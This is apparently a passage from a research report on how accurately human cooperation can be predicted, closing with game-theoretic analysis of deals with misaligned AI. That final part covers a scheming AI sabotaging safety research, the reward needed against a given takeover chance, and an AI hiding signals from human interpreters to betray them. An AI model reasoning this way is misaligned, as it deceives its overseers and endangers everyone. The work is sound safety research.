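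Mistakes have a different source in level-k models. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 calculate perfectly but may be wrong about how others think. Each of them would switch abruptly from defecting to cooperating when the accuracy they believed the predictor had crossed the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma without a predictor, everyone above level 0 defects and level-0 players cooperate half the time, so a cooperation rate of 30% would imply that 60% of people were choosing at random (own calculation).

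A related model, in which each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels, predicted play well in some of the games that Fudenberg and colleagues studied. In games where one action was by far the best reply to random play, the model's predictions were wrong 28% of the time, compared with the lowest achievable error rate of 27%. In games where no action was always worse than another, they were wrong 49% of the time, compared with 41%.

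### Believed and actual accuracy

A person deciding whether to cooperate can only go by how accurate they *think* the predictor is. In Capraro and Halpern's model, only the player's beliefs about the other player matter, not what the other player actually does. But the predictor's payoff depends on how accurate it really is. Neal likewise separates the success rate an outside observer would record from the player's estimate, and assumes the player has good evidence for treating the two as equal.

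A predictor's perceived accuracy can differ greatly from its actual accuracy. People thought the AI in the Newcomb experiments was about 62% accurate, although it forecast nothing. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) also compared AI with a human expert in imagined everyday situations. People gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of cases when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had. People who knew more about AI were more likely to take one box in the money experiments, so the effect does not seem to come from ignorance of the technology.

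An overrated predictor can make people cooperate, at least for a while. If Bob believes that Alice's predictor is right 90% of the time, he has reason to be honest, because 90% is above his threshold of 83.3%. Suppose all trustees believe this, but the predictor is really a coin toss. Alice would earn 20 by ignoring it and trusting everyone, but an average of 10 by following it, since it would turn away half of the honest trustees. Once trustees discovered the truth, they would gain by betraying her (own example).

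A predictor that is accurate enough can still fail if people underrate it. Suppose Alice's predictor is right 95% of the time, but trustees believe it is right only 70% of the time, and so just 10% of them are honest. After a favourable forecast, Alice is only 67.9% sure of honest dealing, so she declines. If the trustees had known the predictor's true accuracy, they would have had a reason to be honest (own example).

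Publishing the predictor's record may not correct the mistake if people slip. In a donation game where b is 1.5 times c, the threshold without slips is 83.3%. Suppose half the population is cooperative, everyone slips 20% of the time, and a predictor reads every disposition correctly. Its published accuracy at forecasting acts would be 80%, and someone comparing that with 83.3% would defect. But its accuracy at reading dispositions is 100%, and with these slips 70% would be enough to make a cooperative disposition worthwhile (own calculation).

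## How well people's cooperation can be predicted

A predictor that errs equally often in both directions must be right more than 71.4% of the time for cooperation to earn more than defection in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and more than 75% of the time in a donation game where the benefit is twice the cost. Experimenters have tested how close people and statistical models come to such figures. They usually report accuracy or an odds ratio, so the values of h, f and J below are this report's calculations from the published numbers unless a study gives them directly.

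### After a conversation

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma for money with each of the other two. The students knew the game was coming and could make promises, which nobody would enforce. They then predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance.

In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined this experiment with two replications and three new studies of their own. The six studies had 702 participants and 1,368 predictions. Everyone talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four, and defectors had a reason to pose as cooperators.

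The paper measures skill with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a cooperator is forecast to cooperate divided by the same odds for a defector. A ratio of 1 means no skill. The combined estimate was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

Many pairs of h and f give the same odds ratio (OR), but discrimination, J, is highest when the two kinds of error are equally common, where it equals (√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1). An odds ratio of 2.19 therefore means that J was at most 0.19, with h at about 60% and f at about 40%. J was probably lower, because people predicted cooperation too often. For example, if h was 80%, f was 65% and J was 0.15.

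| Study | Talk before the game | Participants | Odds ratio | J at most | J needed in that study's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 10 minutes, in pairs | 143 | 2.58 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 60 | 0.90 | below 0 | 0.50 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 84 | 2.19 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 158 | 4.00 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

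The last column assumes equal error rates for studies 2 and 3. The other four experiments used the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2c, so J had to exceed 0.5 for cooperation to pay, which requires an odds ratio of at least 9. In the 1993 experiment, for example, the payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0. Against a partner who acted on forecasts with a J of 0.19, cooperators would have averaged $1.19 and defectors $1.81.

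These figures leave out people who openly said they would defect, because their partners always believed them. Including them would raise J. Knowing the other person may also help, but the evidence is limited. The few participants in Brosig's data who already knew their partners made no mistakes, but the corresponding group in study 1 was right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

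Even weak forecasts can help a trustor who is close to her threshold. Suppose 80% of trustees like Bob are honest, so Alice would lose money by lending to all of them. If she could judge them as well as these students judged each other (h = 60%, f = 40%), a favourable impression would raise the chance that a trustee is honest to about 86%. That is just above the 83.3% she needs, and she would gain between $2,000 and $3,000 on an average loan (own calculation).

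### When the game comes as a surprise

The students in those experiments could question each other about the game. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, removed that opportunity. They put 105 students in same-sex groups of three strangers, let them chat for ten minutes, and only then told them about the game. Each student could keep $3 or transfer it to another member of the group, who would receive double. This is again a donation game with b = 2c.

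About 66% of the choices were cooperative. The students guessed whether each of the other two had cooperated with them, and earned $1 for each correct guess. They got 109 of 206 guesses right. Someone who guessed at random, but predicted cooperation equally often, would have got 108.1 right on average.

If π is the share of people who cooperate, accuracy exceeds chance by 2π(1 − π)J (own derivation). Here the excess is 0.4 percentage points, so J is about 0.01.

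Manson and colleagues think that the students were poor judges of who defects. The students usually expected others to do what they had just done themselves, and about 87% of guesses matched the guesser's own choice toward that person. They guessed after making their own choices, and some may have guessed in a way that justified those choices. With their own choices held constant, they were also more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored high on a scale of callousness and manipulation, but high scorers were actually more likely to defect against someone who had often interrupted them.

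Body language did not help either. An earlier experiment by DeSteno and colleagues had linked four gestures to selfish play: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. In this one, people who made these gestures more often were no more likely to defect.

Two other groups watched the conversations on video. Viewers who learned about the game only after watching had a J of about 0.10, and viewers who knew about it beforehand had a J of about 0.03. Neither result was statistically significant. The first group's apparent skill came entirely from viewers judging the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted.

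People can even be worse than chance at telling cooperators from defectors. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, an undated working paper by Myagkov and Orbell, describes two sets of experiments with 234 students in all. The students sat in view of each other, played five games with unknown partners, and then chose the people they wanted to play with. They had good reason to choose cooperators, but they preferred defectors. Students who had never cooperated in the first five games went unchosen 7% of the time in one set and 8% in the other, compared with 23% and 21% for those who had cooperated more than twice.

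If we count being chosen by anyone as a favourable forecast, J was about −0.15. Cooperators were less likely than defectors to find a partner, so no ratio of benefit to cost would make cooperation pay. Myagkov and Orbell conclude that defectors were better at deceiving than their victims were at detecting deception. But the students came from the same university classes, so some may have picked partners for other reasons, such as friendship or looks.

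### From a face

Online, a predictor may see only a picture or a short video. For *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields filmed 94 students just before they chose whether to split $10 with a partner or try to take it all. If both split, each got $5. If only one tried to take it all, that player got $10 and the other got nothing. If both tried to take it all, neither got anything.

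The researchers then paid 422 people around the world to guess what every player had done. Some raters saw a silent video of two or three seconds, some saw a photograph, some learned only the player's sex, and some saw only an identification number.

In the first round, 74.5% of the players chose to split. The raters correctly identified 59.8% of these cooperators and 44.8% of the defectors, so h was 0.598, f was 0.552 and J was 0.05. Their guesses were right about 56% of the time, well below the 74.5% they would have achieved by guessing "split" for everyone. The title's "better than chance" is accurate only in the sense that J was slightly above zero.

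In this game, a player whose partner defects gets nothing whether they cooperate or defect, so P equals S. As in the trust game, the incentive threshold then depends on the likelihood ratio, h/f, which here must exceed 2. The raters' ratio was 1.08. If a player's partner had acted on the raters' guesses, the player would have earned an average of $2.99 by splitting and $5.52 by trying to take everything.

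Photographs and videos seem to have helped raters in the first round only by revealing whether a player was a man or a woman. Raters spent 8.3 seconds on each video and 3.1 seconds on each photograph but were no more accurate with the videos. Schniter and Shields describe an earlier study by Sylwester and colleagues in which people did better than chance with clips of up to five seconds but not with clips of one or two minutes.

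*The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* reports that raters who took more time were less accurate, particularly about men and defectors, so thinking for longer may even make predictions worse. Raters who expected their own partner to cooperate were better at spotting cooperators, and those who expected defection were better at spotting defectors, but a conditional cooperator needs to be able to spot both.

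### From personal characteristics

Sex predicted the first-round choices in Schniter and Shields's game much better than the raters did. In that round, 86.0% of women and 61.4% of men split. Predicting cooperation for every woman and defection for every man would have given h = 0.61, f = 0.29 and J = 0.32 (own calculation). The sample is small, and the rule would probably do worse with new players.

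Even if this rule held up, it would give nobody a reason to cooperate, because a person's forecast would be the same whatever they decided to do, as it is when the driver judges hitchhikers by their shoes. A trustor can still use such a rule, because she only wants to know how likely the person in front of her is to be honest.

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, collected about 15,700 decisions from past dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. They trained a simple statistical model to predict how much people would give, using only nine personal characteristics, such as age, income, religiosity and number of siblings. The model predicted one of three ranges: up to a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

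The model was right 61.7% of the time. The researchers told their participants, correctly, that this was 85% better than picking a range at random. But roughly 70% of the past decisions fell in the middle range, so always predicting the middle range would have been right more often. In the new experiment, 460 of 754 people (61%) gave an amount in the range the model had predicted for them. These totals don't include the success rates for each range, which are needed to estimate h and f.

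The experiment also tested whether people change their behaviour when they see a forecast of it. Participants who saw no forecast gave 35.8% of their money on average, while those who saw one gave 31.5%. Those who saw a forecast were not significantly more likely to fall outside the predicted range, so the forecasts remained about as accurate even though recipients got less.

One explanation is reactance, the urge to reassert one's freedom when it seems threatened. But seeing the prediction can't be the whole explanation, because in another part of the experiment, people also gave less when they learned that a human "expert" had chosen not to show them their prediction.

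Gorny and colleagues describe an older experiment by Hannah and colleagues that found more open defiance. Participants who believed that a personality test could predict their taste in card designs with medium or high accuracy went against the predictions more often than those who believed its accuracy was low. A conditional cooperator can avoid this reaction by keeping each forecast from the person it is about. To respond to the incentive to cooperate, people need to know that the predictor exists and roughly how accurate it is, but they don't need to see their own forecast.

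### From past choices

Past behaviour is a much better guide to whether someone will cooperate than a face or a conversation. In *Predicting Human Cooperation*, Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) combined 168,386 decisions from earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The experiments covered 30 versions of the game, with different payoffs, lengths and chances of error. They predicted every decision in each version using a statistical model fitted only to the other 29.

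| | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 32,614 | 135,772 |
| Accuracy of the full model | 68% | 86% |
| Accuracy when using only the average cooperation rate | 48% | 62% |

In the first round, the model's only input is the rules of the game, so it makes the same forecast for everyone playing a given version. Within any one version, h and f are therefore equal and J is zero. The model reaches 68% only by predicting from the rules how much people cooperate, which ranged from 10% in one version to 78% in another.

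In later rounds, the model also uses both players' moves from the previous round. The player's own last move was the most useful information, since people who had just cooperated usually did so again. Nay and Vorobeychik do not give separate error rates for cooperators and defectors. If those rates were equal, an accuracy of 86% would mean a J of 0.72. But in the version with 10% cooperation, a model that always forecast defection would be 90% accurate but have a J of zero.

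A forecast based on someone's last move rewards cooperation, because cooperating now makes the next forecast more favourable. But such a forecast, like Tit for Tat, does not help strangers who meet only once.

Predicting that people will repeat their last move can also fail, because they react to how their partner has treated them. In Schniter and Shields's game, cooperation fell from 74.5% in the first round to 53.2% in the second. At least 20 of the 94 players must have changed their choice, so a predictor that expected everyone to repeat their first move would have been right at most 79% of the time (own calculation). Even so, the raters' second-round guesses improved once they had seen what both players did in the first.

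### Groups and individuals

Nay and Vorobeychik also used their model to forecast the average rate of cooperation in each version of the game, without data on how people had played that version. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual rates and a typical error of about 13 percentage points. A simpler model that used only the rules of the game did slightly better, with a typical error of about 11 points. But the simpler model was worse at predicting individual decisions. After the first round, it was right about only 68% of them, compared with 86% for the full model.

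Researchers who use language models to simulate people have found a similar gap. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine models with human players in a large prisoner's dilemma experiment where each player had several neighbours in a network. The model the researchers selected reproduced the overall course of cooperation, which fell early and then levelled off. But its simulated players differed less from each other than the real people did, and responded differently to their neighbours' cooperation.

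Some language models do not match even people's average rate of cooperation. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five models play 100 rounds and compared them with people. When partners changed, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. These were small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, far less capable than the best of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could do.

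A conditional cooperator can use a correct average only as a base rate. Alice can use it to work out whether lending to everybody would pay, but it gives Bob no reason to be honest, because his own behaviour hardly affects it.

### From what people say

A predictor could also ask people what they will do. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) studies how language models predict the choices of people who have been talking with AI agents. Two researchers read each conversation without knowing the outcome and noted whether the person had announced a decision. In games 2 to 5, 96% of the announcements were promises to cooperate, and people broke 27.6% of those promises.

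Someone who had promised to cooperate therefore did so 72.4% of the time. That would be enough for Kreps's trustor, who needs 33.3%, but not for Alice. The comparison is rough because people may keep their word less often when more money is at stake.

Promises distinguish cooperators from defectors less well than the 72.4% suggests. Almost half of all defections (47.6%) came right after a promise to cooperate, so f is 0.48 if we treat a promise as a favourable forecast. The hit rate, h, depends on how many people cooperated without promising to. If nobody did, h would be 1 and J would be 0.52. But if 70% of all choices were cooperative, h would be only 0.54 and J would be 0.06 (own calculations).

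A good predictor would have to detect which promises sound insincere, so the study tests how well each model's forecasts rank cooperative choices above uncooperative ones. It separately tests whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. A model could get the average exactly right and still fail to distinguish honest promises from false ones.

### From mouse movements

The forecasts in the Newcomb experiments by Naito and Shirado were fake, but another team has tried to make real ones. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports that researchers could predict a participant's choice with 73% accuracy before the participant made it, using mouse movements recorded while the participant read about the task and while they chose.

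With equal error rates, 73% accuracy would mean a J of 0.46. That is far above the 0.001 required with Newcomb's usual prizes, and also above the 0.33 required with prizes of $1 and $3. But the published abstract does not give the share of participants who took one box. If it was 73%, a predictor that always forecast one-boxing would be just as accurate, with a J of zero. If it was 43%, as among the people who faced the AI in Naito and Shirado's studies, 73% accuracy would mean a J between 0.37 and 0.53 (own calculation).

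Mouse movements have an advantage over facts such as age or sex because they probably reflect the person's thinking about this particular choice. Someone who adopted a different policy would therefore probably move the mouse differently. But Newcomb's predictor has to fill the box before the player chooses, and a forecast that relies on movements made during the choice leaves almost no time to do so. A forecast from earlier movements would leave enough time, but the participant could then change their mind.

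### How consistent people are

Forecasts may fail because people choose at random or because the predictor lacks the right information. One can separate the two by checking how often people make the same choice when they face the same decision twice.

In a study by Manson and colleagues, each student chose whether to cooperate with each of two partners. Among the 88 students in one of their analyses, 54 cooperated with both partners, 28 defected against both and 6 treated them differently, so 93% made the same choice both times.

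Suppose a predictor saw what a student did to one partner and forecast the same for the other. It would have forecast cooperation for 95% of the choices to cooperate and 10% of the choices to defect, giving a J of 0.85 (own calculation). The students' guesses after ten minutes of conversation had a J of 0.01. The choices were highly predictable, but the students guessed poorly because the conversation didn't reveal what they needed to know.

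If each student had a fixed probability of cooperating and made the two choices independently, the best possible predictor would be right an estimated 93.2% to 96.5% of the time (own derivation from the same data). The lower figure applies if the inconsistency came from a few students who had a 50% chance of cooperating while everyone else was perfectly consistent. The higher figure applies if all students were equally inconsistent.

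This estimate is probably too high for most purposes. The students made both choices in the same sitting, and many may have made one decision and applied it twice. If people change over days or weeks, the maximum accuracy of a forecast made that far ahead is lower. Calculating that maximum requires the share of people who repeat the same choice, which the findings on stability over time mentioned earlier do not include.

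### Measured discrimination and the games it could support

In a donation game, cooperating pays when J exceeds c/b. For each measurement, the table gives the smallest benefit, as a multiple of the cost, at which cooperating would pay if the predictor did as well in a donation game as in the original experiment.

| What the predictor used | Source | h | f | J | b must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
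| Conversation of 10 to 30 minutes, game announced | Sparks and colleagues | 0.60* | 0.40* | at most 0.19 | 5.2c |
| Ten minutes of small talk, game not announced | Manson and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.01 | about 100c |
| Video of that small talk, viewers not forewarned | Manson and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 10c |
| Number, sex, photograph or short video | Schniter and Shields | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 22c |
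| Sex alone | Schniter and Shields | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.32 | no incentive |
| Promises to cooperate | *Words or Deeds?* | unknown | 0.48 | at most 0.52 | 1.9c |
| Mouse movements | Mouse-tracking study | 0.73* | 0.27* | 0.46* | 2.2c |
| Both players' last moves in a repeated game | Nay and Vorobeychik | 0.86* | 0.14* | 0.72* | 1.4c |
| Same person's choice towards someone else | Manson and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.2c |

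An asterisk marks a value that assumes equal error rates. Where J is an upper limit, the range of games it could support is also an upper limit. The rows for mouse movements and last moves would change most if the error rates were not equal, because those experiments gave only an overall accuracy.

The predictors that had only met or seen a stranger could support cooperation only when the other player gains far more than the cooperator gives up. All of them, even the students who had only made small talk, would be accurate enough for Lewis's game, in which leaving $1,000 gives the other player $1 million. None could support cooperation when the other player gains only twice what the cooperator gives up. Predictors with information about how the person had recently behaved could, if the assumption of equal error rates is roughly right.

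Several of the most useful figures are missing. The combined analysis of face-to-face experiments gives no hit and false-alarm rates for the 1993 study, and the mouse-tracking abstract gives no base rate. The share of cooperators who had made a promise is also missing. The table has no row for a current language model that forecasts what a particular person will do in a single game, with separate success rates for cooperators and defectors. It also has no row for people who face the same dilemma again after several weeks, which would show how long a forecast stays accurate. Because every row compares different people or different choices, none directly measures how much a person could improve the forecast of their behavior by becoming more cooperative.

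## Does human unpredictability rule out cooperation between people and AI?

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate with each other but not with people. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines humanity sharing the world with 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person) with different goals. It predicts that the 20 will make deals among themselves and leave humanity out. In one example, people ask one AI to check another's design for microscopic machines. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to sharing the universe equally with any AI that approves its design, and the checker can confirm this commitment from the designer's code. People can't reason reliably about such code, so they have no part in the bargain.

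Two different claims could support this prediction. One is that people are too erratic for an AI to rely on, which matters when the AI has to act first and trust them to do their part later. The other, MIRI's, is that people can't tell a trustworthy AI from a treacherous one, which matters when people have to act first.

### When the AI acts first

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tells a story set in March 2028, when an AI called CoCo-Q does nearly all of a company's software engineering. CoCo-Q secretly has its own goals but is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable AI that is also misaligned, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. Redwood Research thinks the company could have avoided this by paying CoCo-Q to reveal its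 misalignment and stop the sabotage, with the money going to a foundation that represents CoCo-Q's interests.

Suppose the company promises the AI $10 million if it confesses, and the confession is worth $100 million to the company. If the AI stays silent, it has a small chance of influencing the future through its successors, and that chance is worth $1 million to it. If it confesses and the company doesn't pay, the AI gets nothing. The payoffs below are in millions of dollars (own example).

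| AI's payoff, company's payoff | Company pays | Company breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **AI confesses** | 10, 90 | 0, 100 |
| **AI stays silent** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

This is a trust game with the AI as trustor, and its trust threshold is 1/10. In the conversations described earlier, people broke 27.6% of their promises to cooperate. Even if the company broke its promises three times as often, the AI would still gain on average by confessing.

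Human unreliability matters more when silence is worth more to the AI. The middle column shows how likely payment must be for the company's $10 million offer to persuade the AI. The last column shows the smallest reward that would persuade it if people kept 72.4% of such promises (own calculations).

| Value of silence to the AI | Chance of payment must exceed | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|
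| $100,000 | 1% | $140,000 |
| $1 million | 10% | $1.4 million |
| $5 million | 50% | $6.9 million |
| $8 million | 80% | $11.0 million |
| $9.5 million | 95% | $13.1 million |

An offer of $10 million would fail in the last two cases, although it would succeed if people always kept their word. The company could offer more to make up for its unreliability, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly high offer may be less credible. Suppose that breaking the promise would cost the company $5 million in lost reputation, and that it chooses according to the quantal response model, with λ equal to 1 per million dollars. It would keep a promise of $4 million 73% of the time, so that promise would be worth $2.9 million to the AI. It would keep a promise of $6 million only 27% of the time, so that one would be worth $1.6 million. No promise would be worth more than about $2.93 million, so if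 the AI valued its silence at $3 million, the company would have to put the money where it couldn't take it back (own calculation).

The company also needs a reason to pay. In the original example, its incentive threshold is a likelihood ratio of 100/90, or 1.11, which the AI would reach if its forecasts were right 52.6% of the time. An AI that judged people as well as students judged each other after a conversation would be accurate enough. But the AI would also have to act on its forecasts, and it has little reason to do so when a 10% chance of payment is enough to make confessing worthwhile. If half of all companies keep such promises, the AI should confess even after an unfavourable forecast unless its forecasts are more than 90% accurate (own calculation), so a dishonest company would get the confession too. A generous offer therefore makes it easier for the AI to trust the company,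 but can also remove the company's incentive to keep its promise.

### An AI that might take over

The AI's alternative to a deal could be worth far more than $1 million. Redwood Research calls a misaligned AI "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Suppose an AI expects to control everything if it takes over and to get nothing if it fails, and people promise it a share of the future if it doesn't try. The table shows how large that share must be for the AI to prefer the deal. The last column is for an AI whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, so that it values the first few galaxies much more than the last few (own calculations).

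| AI's chance of taking over | Share needed if people always keep their word | Share needed if they do so 72.4% of the time | Same, with square-root satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10% | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 69.1% | 47.7% |
| 80% | 80% | impossible | impossible |

Human unreliability only slightly raises what people must offer a weak AI to make a deal, but it rules out any deal with an AI that is more than 72.4% likely to succeed in taking over. Even perfectly reliable people might refuse to give such an AI what it would demand.

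Early deals can be worth a lot to both sides. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some AI will take over, and an early AI could reduce this to 10% by helping. People who want as much of the future as possible would give that AI up to 22% of the future they keep. If the early AI has a 1% chance of taking over by itself, it should accept 22% if it thinks people are more than 5% likely to honor the deal (own calculation).

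There may be little time to make such a deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes how a company might control one AI so well that the company doesn't need a deal, then find the next AI too powerful to accept anything the company can offer.

It is also unclear who could promise a share of the future. The same essay points out that people alive today can't commit resources that belong to later generations, and that safety researchers can't make promises for the company that owns the AI. A promise that depends on several parties may be unreliable even if each party is fairly reliable. If the company is 90% likely to try to pay, the government 80% likely to let it, and the foundation 95% likely to spend the money as agreed, the AI has only a 68% chance of getting what it was promised (own example).

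### Whether the offer is real

Even perfectly consistent people can be hard for an AI to trust, because the AI also has to consider whether their offer is a test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) explains that companies routinely put AI systems in made-up situations to see how they behave, and that companies choose nearly everything the systems learn about the world. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* likewise describes AIs as being in a very vulnerable epistemic position.

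Suppose 99 of every 100 offers an AI sees are fake, and the company honours all the real ones. The AI in the first example needs a 10% chance of payment, so it should confess only if it sees a sign that is more than 11 times as common in real offers as in fake ones (own calculation).

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes such a sign. A company would reserve a pair of "honesty tags" for statements it wants an AI to believe, and would promise never to lie deliberately between them. It would let only a few administrators use the tags, filter them out of customers' messages, and publish a report each quarter on whether it had followed the rules. The draft allows some exceptions. For instance, the company could put lies between the tags when it had to test whether an AI could withstand any possible input, but only after training that AI not to trust the tags. Under the assumptions above,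 the tags would be good enough if they appeared on every real offer and on fewer than one in eleven fake ones.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* relies more on the AI's own judgement. An AI that does AI research for a company would have to know a lot about how people deceive AIs, so it could estimate how hard it would be to fake the evidence for an offer. If faking the evidence would cost more than honouring the deal, the offer is probably real. But the essay warns that techniques for planting false beliefs in AIs are improving, and suggests that companies may need to stop some of this research if they want AIs to believe them.

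Even a real payment may be worth little to an AI. The law doesn't recognise AIs as persons, so an AI can't own a bank account or sue someone who takes its money. The same essay therefore recommends rewards that the AI can verify and use immediately, and that people can't take back.

### When people act first

In the second kind of bargain, people free an AI and hope that it will reward them later. Nate Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that this would fail. He is answering people who hope that an AI would share the universe with humanity because it followed functional decision theory or a similar theory. Agents that follow these theories can seem friendly because they take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

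Soares replies that these agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. He grants that they should take one box if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, but says this is only because whether the predictor fills the box depends on what they will do. If someone fills the box without predicting their choice, the agents take both boxes. They also defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

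He then imagines a person who has locked up an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI promises to give humanity half the universe if the person lets it out. The person inspects its code, doesn't fully understand it, and guesses that there is a 50% chance the AI will keep its word. This makes the deal worth a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than waiting for someone else to release a worse AI, so the person lets it out.

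Once the AI controls the universe, it can tell that the person would have released it whether or not it was going to share. Many treacherous AIs would have looked the same and persuaded the person in the same way. Keeping the promise would therefore mean giving up half the universe and getting nothing in return.

The person releases honest and treacherous AIs alike, so in the terms used for the earlier games, h and f are both 1 and discrimination J is zero. The person's 50% is a base rate, not a measure of predictive accuracy like the 50.05% needed in Newcomb's problem. If the person thought that 90% of such AIs were honest and so released them all, J would still be zero, and each AI would gain by breaking its promise. Larger stakes wouldn't change this, because the AI always has more if it shares nothing.

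### How much discrimination would be enough

Soares's bargain is a trust game in which the AI is the trustee. If it has promised a share s of the universe, it gets 1 − s by keeping the promise, 1 by breaking it, and 0 if it stays locked up. Keeping the promise is the better policy when

h/f > 1/(1 − s).

If people release every honest AI, J must exceed s. The table shows how the requirement changes with the share (own calculations).

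| Share promised to people | h/f must exceed | Accuracy must exceed, with equal error rates | J must exceed, if h is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 66.7% | 0.5 |
| A tenth | 1.11 | 52.6% | 0.1 |
| A hundredth | 1.01 | 50.25% | 0.01 |
| A millionth | 1.000001 | 50.000025% | 0.000001 |

A person who demanded half the universe would need to predict the AI's behavior correctly only about two times in three, but would also have to refuse to release an AI that looked treacherous. Suppose someone else will soon release another AI, so keeping this one locked up would leave humanity with only 1% of the universe. Releasing it is then worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that it will share. If half of all such AIs are honest, the person should release even one that looks treacherous unless their forecasts are more than 98% accurate (own calculation). People who feel they have no alternative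 will therefore release almost any AI, which removes the AI's reason to be honest.

The required accuracy also depends on the AI's chance of escaping on its own. Soares repeatedly says that a superintelligence would "hack through you like butter", and he assumes this away only for the sake of argument. If the AI had a 40% chance of escaping and taking everything, the required ratio for a half share would rise from 2 to 6. At 50%, the AI would gain nothing from the deal even if people could read its mind perfectly (own calculation).

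### Imitating trustworthiness

An AI that means to keep its promise has a reason to make itself easy to understand. Soares argues that it has an even stronger reason to become "faux-legible", meaning that it only seems easy to understand. For example, it could hide a password in a part of its mind that people can't interpret. Other superintelligences would find the password and know they could cooperate with it, while people would notice nothing and be betrayed.

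*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such an AI to a used-car dealer who sells good cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing, so at a price of $8,000 the buyer needs to be more than 80% sure that the car works. But a dealer who recognises a gullible customer will offer a broken car, so the dealer's record with mechanics doesn't show what that customer will get.

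Imitation raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose people can recognise every honest AI, and a treacherous one can fool them with probability m. The ratio h/f is then 1/m, and keeping a promise to share a fraction s of the universe is worthwhile as long as people catch more than a fraction s of fakes. They would have to catch more than half of all fakes to protect a promise of half the universe, but only more than one in a hundred to protect a promise of a hundredth (own derivation). Soares gives good reasons to expect a superintelligence to be an excellent deceiver, but his conclusion holds for small shares only if its deception is almost perfect.

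He accepts this consequence. He estimates that an AI would keep even a single star system if it thought the chance that the person had detected its real intentions was as low as the chance of a coin landing heads about 75 times in a row, or roughly one in 4 × 10²² (own calculation). He thinks a superintelligence could be that sure, because people leave evidence of their mistakes, and after its release it could see that the person had looked in the wrong place.

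This argument is strongest if the person had no chance of looking in the right place. Suppose instead that the person picks 1% of the AI's mind at random and understands that part completely, and that treachery would show up in only one place. A treacherous AI then has a 1% chance of staying locked up, so before the inspection, a policy of sharing half a percent of the universe is better for the AI than sharing nothing. Afterwards, the AI can see that the person looked elsewhere. The reasoning that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to the rescued hitchhiker implies that it should still share the half percent (own argument). An AI that followed causal or evidential decision theory would not, unless something bound it to its policy.

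### A small share

One commenter on Soares's essay accepts his argument about large shares but thinks a misaligned AI is still fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. A millionth of the reachable universe would be an enormous amount for humanity. The commenter complains that Soares sets out to refute this possibility but spends much of the essay discussing a half share, and that he almost concedes the point when he returns to small ones.

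The thresholds support the commenter up to a point. For a share of a millionth, people need only the slightest ability to distinguish honest AIs from treacherous ones. But J must still be above zero for the particular AI they face, and Soares claims it would be closer to zero than even this threshold. There are no past superintelligences from which to measure it. The commenter also warns that an AI willing to spare a tiny share might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict, or because it was racing other AIs to take control.

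Another commenter asks whether humans who built a friendly AI in other branches of the universe might offer the hostile one resources in exchange for sparing humanity here. Soares doubts it, because they would get more by using their resources at home and would not know which of many possible hostile AIs to trade with. He thinks aliens are more likely to buy recordings of human minds from the AI one day, but that would depend on the aliens' kindness, not on any bargain people had made.

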